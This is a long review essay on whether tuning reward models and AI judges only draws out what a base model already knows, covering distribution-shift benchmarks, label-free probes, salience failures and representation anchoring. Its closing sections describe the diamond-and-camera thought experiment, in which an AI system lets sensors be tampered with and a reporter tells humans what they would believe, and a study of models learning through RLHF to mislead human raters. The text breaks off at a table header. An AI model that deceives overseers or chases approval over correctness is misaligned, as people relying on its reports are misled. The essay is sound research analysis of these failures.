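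With a model of 32 billion parameters, the probe beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on one benchmark that tests judges of answers about images, and roughly matched it on two others. The probe learned more from the damaged captions than from the same number of curated preference pairs. The model's weights never changed, so its activations already contained the information the probe used. But human preferences may have shaped those activations, because the model had been through post-training. Li and colleagues also used a labelled benchmark to choose which layer to read.

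Li and colleagues could draw out what this model knew without a probe. On the one benchmark where they compared the two methods, the model averaged 64.6% when they asked it to judge, and the probe averaged 59.9%. Asking may work much better after post-training, which teaches a model to answer questions, than it did with Wen and colleagues' base models.

For judging steps in mathematical reasoning, however, a judge trained without human labels was more accurate than one that was simply asked. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Brbic, 2026) used a model's next-token probabilities to locate the first mistake in each of many solutions, scoring the whole batch together. The judge trained this way was up to 15 points more accurate, and it was about as useful for choosing between solutions as judges trained on human labels.

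### An assistant trained on its own preferences

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train chat assistants. They first had Claude 3 Haiku label about 6,000 pairs of answers from the data Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. The only guidance was to choose the answer that was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". A reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest of the nearly 400,000 pairs. A final reward model, trained on all the pairs, scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

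The researchers used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the one trained on human labels, as judged by the reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both did far worse than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for longer on more data and won 92% of its comparisons with the assistant trained on human labels.

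In a later version of the study, Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant trained without human labels matched the human-supervised one on average, doing better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code. If human labels mainly pointed the model towards preferences it already had, they should have been easiest to replace for chat and safety, where the model had plenty of human opinion to draw on. Labels for mathematics and code can also mark an answer as wrong when the model would have missed the error.

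### When more labels pull ahead

The number of human labels also mattered. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on 512 or about 5,000 pairs. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat the one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average. But training on human labels for the same 5,000 pairs worked better than training on ICM's. Much of human labels' advantage over ICM's came from two difficult test sets, one of chat answers and one of mathematics, where most of the reward models scored close to chance and the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

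Wen and colleagues weren't surprised, because a model's latent abilities limit what a label-free method can achieve. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) makes the same point about all rewards based on a model's own probabilities. But this explanation implies that human labels took the model past its latent abilities, which is impossible if tuning only elicits what the model already knows.

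Shrivastava and colleagues found a similar pattern on Alpaca and GSM8K. When they increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on the datasets' own labels gained about 10 percentage points. The label-free methods they tested gained less, and most gained nothing. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy. They did not test ICM at this size.

They conclude that the larger training runs probably taught the model something new. Someone who thinks tuning only elicits what the model already knows could answer that the label-free methods failed to bring out all of that knowledge. This is possible, since simply asking the model had missed so much. But a defender of this view would then have to find a better method that gains the missing ten points without the extra labels.

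## How tuned reward models fare on tasks unlike their training data

Most of the judges described so far were tested on pairs that closely resembled their training pairs. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to tune a model and the data used to test it, such as when a judge is tuned on cooking questions and tested on mathematics.

Tasks unlike a reward model's training data provide a sharp test of the idea that tuning only elicits what the base model already knows. If the base model has a general grasp of what people want from an answer, and tuning brings it out, the choice of tuning examples shouldn't matter much. A reward model tuned on cooking answers should also pick the better mathematics answer. If it can't, tuning brought out something narrower, or taught the model something specific to cooking answers.

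Testing a reward model on unfamiliar tasks can understate or overstate its base model's general grasp of human preferences. A reward model tuned on cooking labels may fail on mathematics even if the base model has that grasp, because tuning selected another criterion that fit the labels equally well. A reward model may also succeed when the base model lacks that grasp. Good answers to most questions are fluent and on topic, so a reward model that detects only fluency will seem to have it on many tasks.

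### Large shifts and traps

In 2023, Clymer and colleagues built GENIES, a set of 69 distribution shifts for reward models. They tuned the base model LLaMA-30B to pick the answer that better follows an instruction, and then tested it on a different kind of instruction.

Some of the shifts are simply large, such as from Python to US history, from easy problems to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. Others are traps, in which a feature associated with good answers in training is associated with bad ones in the test. In a simplified example, a user asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and adds that anyone who used them would receive $100. A model judging how well answers follow instructions should still prefer the one without capitals.

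LLaMA-30B did well on many of the large shifts. After tuning on Python problems, it chose the right answer to 84% of the history questions. It did much worse on the traps. After tuning on mathematics, it got 45.6% of the questions that offered rewards for disobedience right, slightly below chance. The same model reached 91.9% after a little direct training on such questions, so it could make the judgement, but tuning on mathematics did not bring it out.

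Clymer and colleagues kept 15 of the 69 shifts as a benchmark. They chose a varied set on which ordinary fine-tuning transferred badly, so averages over these 15 understate how well tuning usually transfers.

### Measuring what tuning brings out

A reward model can do badly on a new task because tuning failed to bring out what the model knew, or because the model knew too little in the first place. A low score on Spanish questions, for example, may only mean that the pretraining data contained little Spanish. To separate these cases, Clymer and colleagues compare three accuracies on the new task:

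- S is the accuracy of the model tuned on the original task.
- Z is the accuracy of the untuned model, which "picks" whichever answer it gives the higher average probability per token.
- T, the target-tuned capability, is the accuracy the model reaches after tuning on up to 650 examples of the new task, with whichever tuning method works best.

They then calculate two scores:

elicitation = S / T

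differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

Suppose the tuned judge gets 66% of the new pairs right, the untuned model gets 60%, and a model tuned on the new task gets 95%. Elicitation is 66 / 95, or 69%. Differential elicitation is (66 − 60) / 95, or about 6%. Tossing a coin would give an elicitation of 50 / 95, or 53%, so the 69% is less impressive than it sounds. Differential elicitation is more informative because it leaves out what the untuned model could already do. In this example, even perfect transfer would give a differential elicitation of only (95 − 60) / 95, or 37%.

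Some test sets contain giveaways. In the datasets about flattery, the right answer always goes with particular prompts, so a model tuned on them could score well without judging anything. Clymer and colleagues therefore measured T on a version of these datasets without the giveaways.

### Small gains on the hardest shifts

Clymer and colleagues compared seven methods on the 15 shifts. LoRA changes the model's computation, and prompt tuning trains a soft prompt. Few-shot prompting puts five examples from the original task before the new task. The other four methods read the model's activations without changing its weights.

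The best of these four, mass mean shift, works much like a linear probe. It records activations at the last token of each training answer, from the 48 attention heads that best separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the text to another. The difference between the average activations for preferred and rejected answers gives a direction. For a new pair, the method checks whether the difference between the two answers' activations points the same way.

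Mass mean shift achieved an average differential elicitation of 12%, compared with 4% for LoRA, 1% for few-shot prompting and −1% for prompt tuning. A method that matched the target-tuned capability on every shift would have scored 48%. Random guessing scored −1%, so the untuned model was barely better than chance on these tasks, and LoRA was only slightly better than the untuned model.

The ranking changed when the training and test data matched, with LoRA scoring 94% and mass mean shift 86%. LoRA, the more flexible method, learned the training task better but transferred less of what it learned, as one would expect if it was partly learning features of the training data that don't matter elsewhere.

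However, nearly two-thirds of mass mean shift's lead over LoRA, summed across the paper's results for each shift, comes from a single trap. Its training pairs always have the shorter answer as the preferred one, and its test pairs always have the longer one. Random guessing beat the untuned model by 52 points of differential elicitation, which means the untuned model got almost every test pair wrong. LoRA did no better, while mass mean shift gained 63 points, reaching roughly 60% accuracy. The training labels fitted both "prefer the better answer" and "prefer the shorter answer", and the model tuned with LoRA chose by length.

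### Where tuning lost to the untuned model

On some shifts, tuning on another task made the judge worse than the untuned model. The table gives differential elicitation, in percent, for the five methods whose results Clymer and colleagues list for each shift. LAT and CRA are other ways to find a direction in the activations from labelled pairs. CCS looks for a direction along which "yes" and "no" are opposite answers to the same question, and it uses no preference labels.

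| Tuned on → tested on | LoRA | Mass mean shift | LAT | CRA | CCS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy code → hard code | −6 | −9 | −24 | 0 | −23 | −28 |
| General instructions → visual-pattern puzzles | −17 | −8 | −10 | −7 | −27 | −28 |
| General instructions → requests for a wrong answer | −9 | −8 | −6 | −5 | 38 | 36 |
| Mathematics → r/ChangeMyView upvotes | 28 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 19 |

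None of the five methods beat the untuned model on hard code or on the puzzles, a text version of Raven's matrices, which is a pattern-completion test. If target-tuned capability on hard code was close to 100%, the untuned model was right about 78% of the time and the LoRA judge about 72%. Under the same assumption, the figures for the puzzles are 78% and 61%.

These losses count against the idea that tuning brings out a general sense of what makes an answer good. The untuned model's probabilities already favoured the right program in most pairs, and tuning on easier programs made it somewhat less accurate. The losses are still consistent with the elicitation ceiling, because a tuned judge that does worse than the untuned model is still below it.

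Another misleading task requests an incorrect answer to a school science question. The untuned model favours the correct answer about 82% of the time, and four of the methods did even worse. CCS gained 38 points over the untuned model, but random guessing would have gained 36.

Of the shifts in the table, r/ChangeMyView is the closest to a question of taste. People on this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and the judge has to predict which of two replies got more upvotes. After tuning on mathematics with LoRA, the judge did about nine points better than chance. Its gain over the untuned model was 28 points, the largest in the table, but 19 of those points only made up for the untuned model doing worse than chance.

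It isn't clear how well anyone could predict the r/ChangeMyView labels. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels overall, but with only 14 of the 23 from r/ChangeMyView, or 61%. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and a judge trained on many thousands of the forum's votes might do better than one student. Still, the low figure suggests that upvotes there depend on more than the quality of the argument, such as who was reading that day. If so, a general knowledge of what makes a good answer would be of limited help, however well tuning elicited it.

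### The same mistakes before and after tuning

Across all 69 shifts, the LoRA-tuned judge tended to do well where the untuned model did well, with a correlation of 0.7. The two also got many of the same pairs wrong. The tuned judge agreed with the untuned model more often (70% of test pairs) than it chose the right answer (66%).

One of three explanations Clymer and colleagues considered was that the tasks both models failed might be too hard for LLaMA-30B. But when LLaMA-30B was tuned on each task directly, its accuracy was close to 100% on most of them, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with how well the tuned judge did.

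The tuned judge might instead have learned to pick the more probable answer. This rule is right 78% of the time in the training data for the large shifts, so it would be easy to learn. But if the judge had learned it from the training pairs, its mistakes should resemble the untuned model's most when the rule worked best in training. That correlation was weak (0.2).

They find salience the more promising explanation, though they call the evidence weak. A model may pick up features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, more readily than rare ones. Answers with those features also tend to be more probable, so the two models would err in the same cases even if the tuned one did not use probability.

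Pretraining would then largely determine what tuning brings out, as the elicitation view predicts. But tuning would bring out whichever judgement was most salient among those that fit the labels, and, contrary to that view, this need not be a judgement about what people want.

Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, larger models transferred better across the large shifts but not, on average, across the traps. The tuned and untuned models also shared more of their mistakes as they grew.

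### How far GENIES can be trusted

Clymer and colleagues use "zero-shot" in an unusual sense. They compared the probabilities LLaMA-30B assigned to the two texts, which depend partly on how common the wording is, and never asked it which answer was better. The few-shot method did the same after five examples, and its accuracy across tasks correlated with the zero-shot accuracy at 0.94. GENIES therefore doesn't show how tuning compares with a good prompt. A capable model that reasoned about the instruction "give a wrong answer" before choosing would be much more likely to choose correctly.

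Some failures were also easy to correct. One trap tests whether a judge prefers answers that imitate a user's mistakes. When Clymer and colleagues replaced just six of the 650 training examples with examples from this trap, accuracy rose dramatically. Six labels can supply at most six bits, which is enough to choose among 64 rules but far too little to teach a model what flattery is. The other 644 labels were consistent with several judgements the model could already make, and the six new ones determined which it used. Not all failures were so easy to correct. The judge that preferred short answers kept doing so even when a tenth of its training examples favoured long ones.

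Target-tuned capability is also an imperfect measure, because tuning on the new task can add a skill as well as reveal one. After tuning, a LLaMA model with only 7 billion parameters scored 99% on puzzles that list facts such as "F is denser than G" and ask which material comes second. Clymer and colleagues found this score suspiciously high and think tuning may have built a new circuit, or internal mechanism, for that one kind of puzzle. If so, T overstates what the model knew beforehand, and the 48% ceiling includes some ability that no other training task could have elicited.

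### From one preference dataset to another

GENIES mostly pairs clearly good answers with clearly bad ones. In May 2026, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested shifts between datasets meant to record the same sort of preference, using three for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. The researchers tuned on only one dataset at a time and tested on the other two in its group.

The experiments used Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong set-up, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervising an 8-billion-parameter one, and were all repeated with two Qwen models.

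The table shows results for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. The anchored student was trained with an extra term, explained below.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large model, small model's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Anchored large model, small model's labels | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
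| Large model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large model, correct labels from the test dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

A judge that was right about three-quarters of the time on HelpSteer3 was close to chance on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Tuning on better HelpSteer3 labels helped, but even with correct labels the judge scored 11.6 points lower than one tuned on Anthropic's own labels.

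Across all the datasets and both model families, the ordinary students averaged 6.37 points below a large model tuned on the test dataset. The researchers attributed most of this gap, 5.22 points, to tuning on correct labels from a different dataset, and the other 1.15 points to replacing those labels with a weak model's.

The datasets measure different things, though. In Anthropic's data, people chose between two short replies, while HelpSteer3's raters graded how strongly they preferred one of two much longer answers. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. The preferred answer is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but only 34% of the pairs in RAIL, one of the harmlessness sets. A judge that understood helpfulness perfectly in general could still lose points by not matching a particular dataset's conventions. The researchers can't say how much of the gap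 comes from these differences and how much from narrow learning.

### Holding the model near its starting point

The extra term in the anchored student's training is called representation anchoring. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the large model as it was before tuning. During tuning, they run each answer through both copies and compare the final layer's activations:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared difference between the two sets of activations

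The preference loss trains the student to match the small model's labels, and the second part trains it to keep representing answers as it did before. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. After training, the frozen copy is no longer needed.

With anchoring, the average gap on unfamiliar datasets fell from 6.37 to 5.45 points. The gap was 5.22 points even with correct labels, so anchoring cut the extra loss from weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. Anchoring also helped on the original dataset, where the anchored students outperformed models tuned on correct labels by an average of 0.11 points.

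Too strong an anchor reduces the gain in accuracy. For the Llama student tuned on HelpSteer3, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowered accuracy on Anthropic's data from 61.2% to 58.2%, still above the 54.4% it reached without an anchor. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) had taken a related approach, in which the reward model continues training on text generation while it learns to score answers. This also made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

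Someone who thinks tuning only elicits existing knowledge can cite the anchoring result as support. If the starting model already represents what makes an answer helpful, tuning should work better when it is limited in how much it can disturb those representations. With a light anchor, it usually did. The researchers also trained a linear probe on each student's activations, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic's data, the probe scored 60.0% with the anchored student and 55.1% with the ordinary one, which shows that ordinary tuning had made general information about preferences harder to read.

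The 5.22 points offer some support for the view that tuning adds information, because correct labels from the test dataset gave the model something it didn't get from its starting knowledge and another dataset's labels combined. Anchoring hardly reduced that part of the gap. With anchoring, a Qwen student that learned from HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic's data, below its small teacher's 59.4%.

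Both readings can be right if tuning has two effects. It can disturb useful representations, which anchoring limits, and it can teach the model what a particular group of raters likes, which anchoring can't do. The experiment doesn't show whether a prompt could have closed the rest of the gap, because the researchers didn't test one. Their starting models had also been through post-training, so the representations worth preserving may come partly from earlier human feedback.

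### When labels narrow a judgement

Probes show a similar effect without any change to the model. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* fitted probes to Llama 3.1 70B on each of six datasets, from news summaries to everyday reasoning, and tested each probe on the other five. Some probes were trained on labels. The rest were found without labels, by measuring the difference in the model's activations between a prompt that named answer 1 as better and one that named answer 2, then taking the direction in which these differences varied most.

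The label-free probes transferred better than the labelled ones in 22 of the 30 tests, tied in three and did worse in five. A probe trained on labelled news summaries from the SummEval dataset scored 0.78 on choosing the sensible ending to a story, while its label-free counterpart scored 0.99. These are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. The label-free probes also found much the same direction on every dataset, while the labelled probes found directions with little in common.

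This is good evidence that the model has a general way of marking one option as better, and that training a probe on labels can make it rely less on that and more on the details of one task. On the tasks they were trained on, though, the labelled probes usually matched people's preferences better. The label-free method also needs one bit of outside information, because it finds a line through the activations but not which end means "better".

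What carries over also depends on how developers use the labels. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with judges made by direct preference optimization. The second kind scores an answer by how much tuning raised its probability:

score = β × log(probability after tuning / probability before tuning)

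The ordinary reward model and the other kind did about equally well on data like their training data, with the ordinary one ahead in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data, the ordinary one was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the other kind's accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower. Both learned from the same labels and started from the same models, so neither the labels nor the models' prior knowledge can explain the difference.

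Tuned reward models do better on tasks related to their training data than on distant ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a model trained on mathematics problems to judge reasoning steps. It transferred to physics and chemistry but did significantly worse on psychology and history. Being able to follow a derivation is presumably useful in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and less so in psychology and history. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that even within one field, nearly all tuned judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions.

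### Tuned and prompted judges on unfamiliar tasks

In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) compared tuned judges with the same models given a proper prompt, which GENIES did not do. They used two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted for Basque. They tuned each model to grade answers from 1 to 5 using 100,000 machine-written examples, which they also translated into Spanish and Basque. They then tested the tuned models on grades made in the same way and on FLASK, where three people graded each answer.

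The table gives the correlation between the judge's grades and the correct ones in English, where 1 would be perfect.

| Judge | Familiar grading, untuned | Familiar grading, tuned | Human grades, untuned | Human grades, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.526 | 0.841 | 0.301 | 0.393 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.803 | 0.900 | 0.594 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.844 | – | 0.684 | – |

Tuning helped both models on grading tasks like those in their training data. When tested against human grades, it helped the small model and hurt the large one, and the prompted GPT-5.2 outperformed them all. The paper reports somewhat different figures for the large model elsewhere, but they show the same effect. The pattern was the same in Spanish and Basque.

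Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the knowledge to grade well, so even loosely related training helped, while the large model already had it. With each pass through the training data, the large model gave more answers a 5. Grades bunched at the top hide differences between answers, so part of the drop may come from how the model used the scale. But it graded conciseness and readability slightly better than before, and logic and factual accuracy worse. Tuning on machine-written grades apparently made it give more weight to style.

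Tuning can also make a judge worse at questions that take a different form from those it was trained on. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge tuned on labelled examples to say whether a single image was safe. When asked which of two images was safer, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. The untuned model scored 73.1%, so it could make the comparison before tuning. A judge trained by reinforcement learning did much better on the new question, so the drop came from the kind of tuning rather than from tuning in general.

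*JudgePanel* (2026) found that models built for judging did not consistently beat general ones across four benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B, a general chat model, scored 63.1% on JudgeBench, while DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a specialised judge, scored 56.5%. These models differ in size and origin, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same model before and after tuning. However, the study's own tuned judge ranked above every model it was compared with, including much larger ones.

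Model size may also matter less for some tuned judges than for others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used recent benchmarks to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers. Reward models that output only a score gained little from growing to 70 billion parameters, while those that write a critique first gained a lot between 7 and 32 billion. If a bigger model knows more about what people like, a single score seems to be a poor way to elicit that knowledge.

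Popular benchmarks can fail to detect these weaknesses. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, rewrote questions from six existing tests and searched the answers for pairs on which two reward models disagreed most. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4 which answer was better. Claude agreed with one reward model 91.6% of the time and with another only 24.9%. The resulting ranking of the ten models differed greatly from their ranking on RewardBench 2.

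The 24.9% agreement rate is less alarming than it looks. The test uses only pairs on which two reward models disagree, so when one agrees with Claude the other usually doesn't, and the ten agreement rates average 50%. The verdicts also come from Claude, a prompted model, rather than from people. The study shows that reward models with similar benchmark scores can differ sharply on unfamiliar questions, but it can't show that Claude was right.

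People's preferences can also differ on the same task. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on answers that are equally correct and differ only in style. The best of the 24 models chose the preferred answer in 69.97% of pairs. A reward model may recognise every style in the test and still choose wrongly, because it has no information about which one the reader prefers.

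## Telling a model which of its judgements to use

A language model can judge the same text in several ways. Given a political statement, it may be able to tell whether the statement is true, which party's supporters would agree with it, whether a hurried rater would approve of it, and whether it reads well. These judgements often agree, so one set of labels can fit all of them. Tuning then affects which judgement the model uses.

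Getting this choice right can make a model a much better judge without teaching it anything about the answers. Suppose a model has two ways of choosing between stories. Its default agrees with a forum's readers 55% of the time, and the other agrees 75% of the time. Switching raises agreement by 20 points and takes only one bit of information but, as with the 1,024 rules, that bit has to come from people, not the model.

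*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as learning to simulate many characters, and post-training as eliciting and refining one of them, the assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's activations linked to character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. Both papers support the representation premise. But different characters would prefer different answers, so a model that can simulate more characters also has more judgements to choose from.

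### Whichever feature stands out

Methods that use no labels tend to pick whichever feature is most salient. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raised this objection early on.

They were responding to CCS (contrast-consistent search), the label-free probe that GENIES also tested. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) had introduced it as a way to find what a model knows. The probe gives each version of a question, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", a probability of being true, and training reduces this loss:

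loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite answers. The second is zero when the probe is certain. The method relies on the expectation that few features of a model other than its knowledge will satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, even though the probe's output does not depend on which answer is true. The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them.

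To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS and two other label-free methods on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The methods were good at separating positive reviews from negative ones. But when the researchers randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50%. The two other methods now sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting values.

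Next, they replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, who "thinks" each review is positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, they wrote in the prompt that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers about companies but were correct about everything else, though the other methods mostly gave the right answers.

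Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than Alice's opinion. Either way, the probes did not detect the review's sentiment. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all of the experiments, so the model still contained the information, and the labels were enough to pick it out.

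Better consistency rules might not help. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to have many features for such beliefs, whereas a defender of label-free methods had suggested there would be few enough for people to list them and pick the right one.

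### A professor's opinion and a politician's party

Text in real datasets rarely ends in "Banana", so Canavan and colleagues designed more natural tests. They compared several label-free probes and prompting methods, including repeated few-shot labelling. They also trained an "easy-to-hard" probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would work on harder questions. For the tests of salience, they used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and had it answer without reasoning first.

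The first test used pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong. The researchers picked one solution from each pair at random and added a cue in its favour or changed its style:

- In the sycophancy version, the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as that solution.
- In the punctuation version, the solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
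- In the tense version, the solution was in the past or future tense.

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy with the punctuation cue, and within two with the tense cue. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it was more salient to the model.

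It may also have been more believable. In most text, a professor's answer to a school mathematics problem is good evidence, and without labels the model could not learn that this professor was right only half the time. The drop is therefore partly due to a reasonable assumption that was false in this dataset.

The second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all of the label-free and easy-to-hard methods' answers still did. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes. A model this small may also lack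 the facts needed to check many of the statements, which would leave political leaning as the main basis for its answers.

The result was similar on Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. The task was to judge whether each comment was sexually explicit, but every method except repeated few-shot labelling gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

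### Lopsided training sets and questions of value

Many label-free methods work best when about half of the training statements are true. Nobody can check this without labels, so Canavan and colleagues tested how much it matters by varying the share of correct GSM8K solutions from 0% to 100%. Training on correct solutions alone made CCS and a similar probe significantly worse. Training on incorrect solutions alone did no harm and sometimes helped. This surprised the researchers because their procedure subtracts the average activations for each ending, "True" or "False". If every solution is wrong, every version ending in "True" is a false statement, so subtracting the averages should have removed the information about truth along with the information about the ending.

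This problem matters less for preference pairs, because each pair has one preferred and one rejected answer. It could matter more for a judge that decides whether single answers are acceptable, since most of a good chatbot's answers may be acceptable.

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what the law or government ought to do. Good scores would be very high for correct solutions, very low for incorrect ones, and in the middle for the political claims, which have no agreed answer. For this test the researchers used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and measured

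relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all the scores

with equal weight on the two kinds of claim. A judge that gives political claims the same spread of scores as mathematics gets 50%. One that puts all the political claims at the same middling score gets close to 100%.

Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones well, with an AUC above 0.8, but none of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the political and mathematical claims had the same average score, 60% would mean that the political scores varied two-thirds as much as the mathematical ones. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, adds that repeated few-shot labelling ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. A judge of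 preferences that did this would present one group's preferences as everyone's.

A probe trained with labels did well on the same test. The labels marked solutions as correct or incorrect and gave the political claims a target of 0.5. So the model's activations could support the right behaviour once someone had specified it.

### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues also tried to make the methods more robust. They combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some had found the right feature. In one version, they reversed the answers of any probe that disagreed with the rest of the group on most examples before adding it. In another, they gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy number comparisons. They also trained single probes on the CCS loss and the easy labels together.

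Combining probes stopped political leaning from dominating on LIAR but didn't stop toxicity from dominating on Civil Comments. The new methods sometimes beat the old ones, but none was reliable across the tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods when they had no correct labels to check against.

The study covers only prompts and probes. It doesn't include fine-tuning on a model's own labels, which worked well in earlier experiments on preferences, or the confidence loss used in weak-to-strong training. Those methods could be more robust, but they also lack direct information about which feature people want.

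### What raters pick and what they would endorse

"Knowing human preferences" can mean predicting which answer raters will pick, or judging which answer people would endorse if they were well informed. These two competing judgements are especially easy to confuse. Accuracy on Reddit upvotes and chatbot comparisons measures the first.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. Can I fry it for breakfast?" Answer A reads, "Yes! Just fry it until it's steaming hot, because the heat kills any bacteria. Day-old rice makes the best fried rice." Answer B reads, "Throw it away. Bacteria in rice left at room temperature can produce a toxin that survives frying. Next time, put the rice in the fridge soon after cooking."

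Suppose 65 of 100 raters choose A, which is friendly and gives a plausible reason, but 95 would choose B if they knew about the toxin. A capable model could make both judgements. It may have learned about the toxin from food-safety pages and about what hurried readers like from the rest of its training data.

Training a reward model on the raters' choices favours the first judgement. With the usual penalty, a judge that gives A a 65% chance pays an average of

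−0.65 log(0.65) − 0.35 log(0.35) ≈ 0.65

per rater, while a judge that follows the informed view and gives A a 5% chance pays

−0.65 log(0.05) − 0.35 log(0.95) ≈ 1.97.

The two judgements may agree on almost everything else. But if 200 of 10,000 pairs are like this one, and each has one label, the informed judgement's total loss is about 264 higher. Training would push the model away from the informed judgement, even if the model had used it by default. The tuned judge would then recommend the rice and score higher on a test made from the same raters' choices.

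### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out a general form of this worry. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many plans, predicts what a camera would show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let someone tamper with the camera so that the video looks fine after the diamond has gone. To predict that video, the system must in some sense have worked out that the tampering would happen.

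People would like to ask it directly. They could add a "reporter", a part that reads the system's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- A direct translator reports what the system has worked out.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

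On the simple scenes, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so the labels can't distinguish between them. On a scene with hidden tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel any of the training scenes, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it predicts the mistakes too. Burns and colleagues saw something similar when their large models partly learned to copy a weaker model's errors.

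Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would work in every case they can think of, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. Their argument shows that tuning could select the wrong reporter, but not how often it would.

### Learning to convince raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when ratings don't match correctness. They used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter models either to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, or to write programs. The rewards stood in for human approval. People then judged the outputs, with up to three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

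| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
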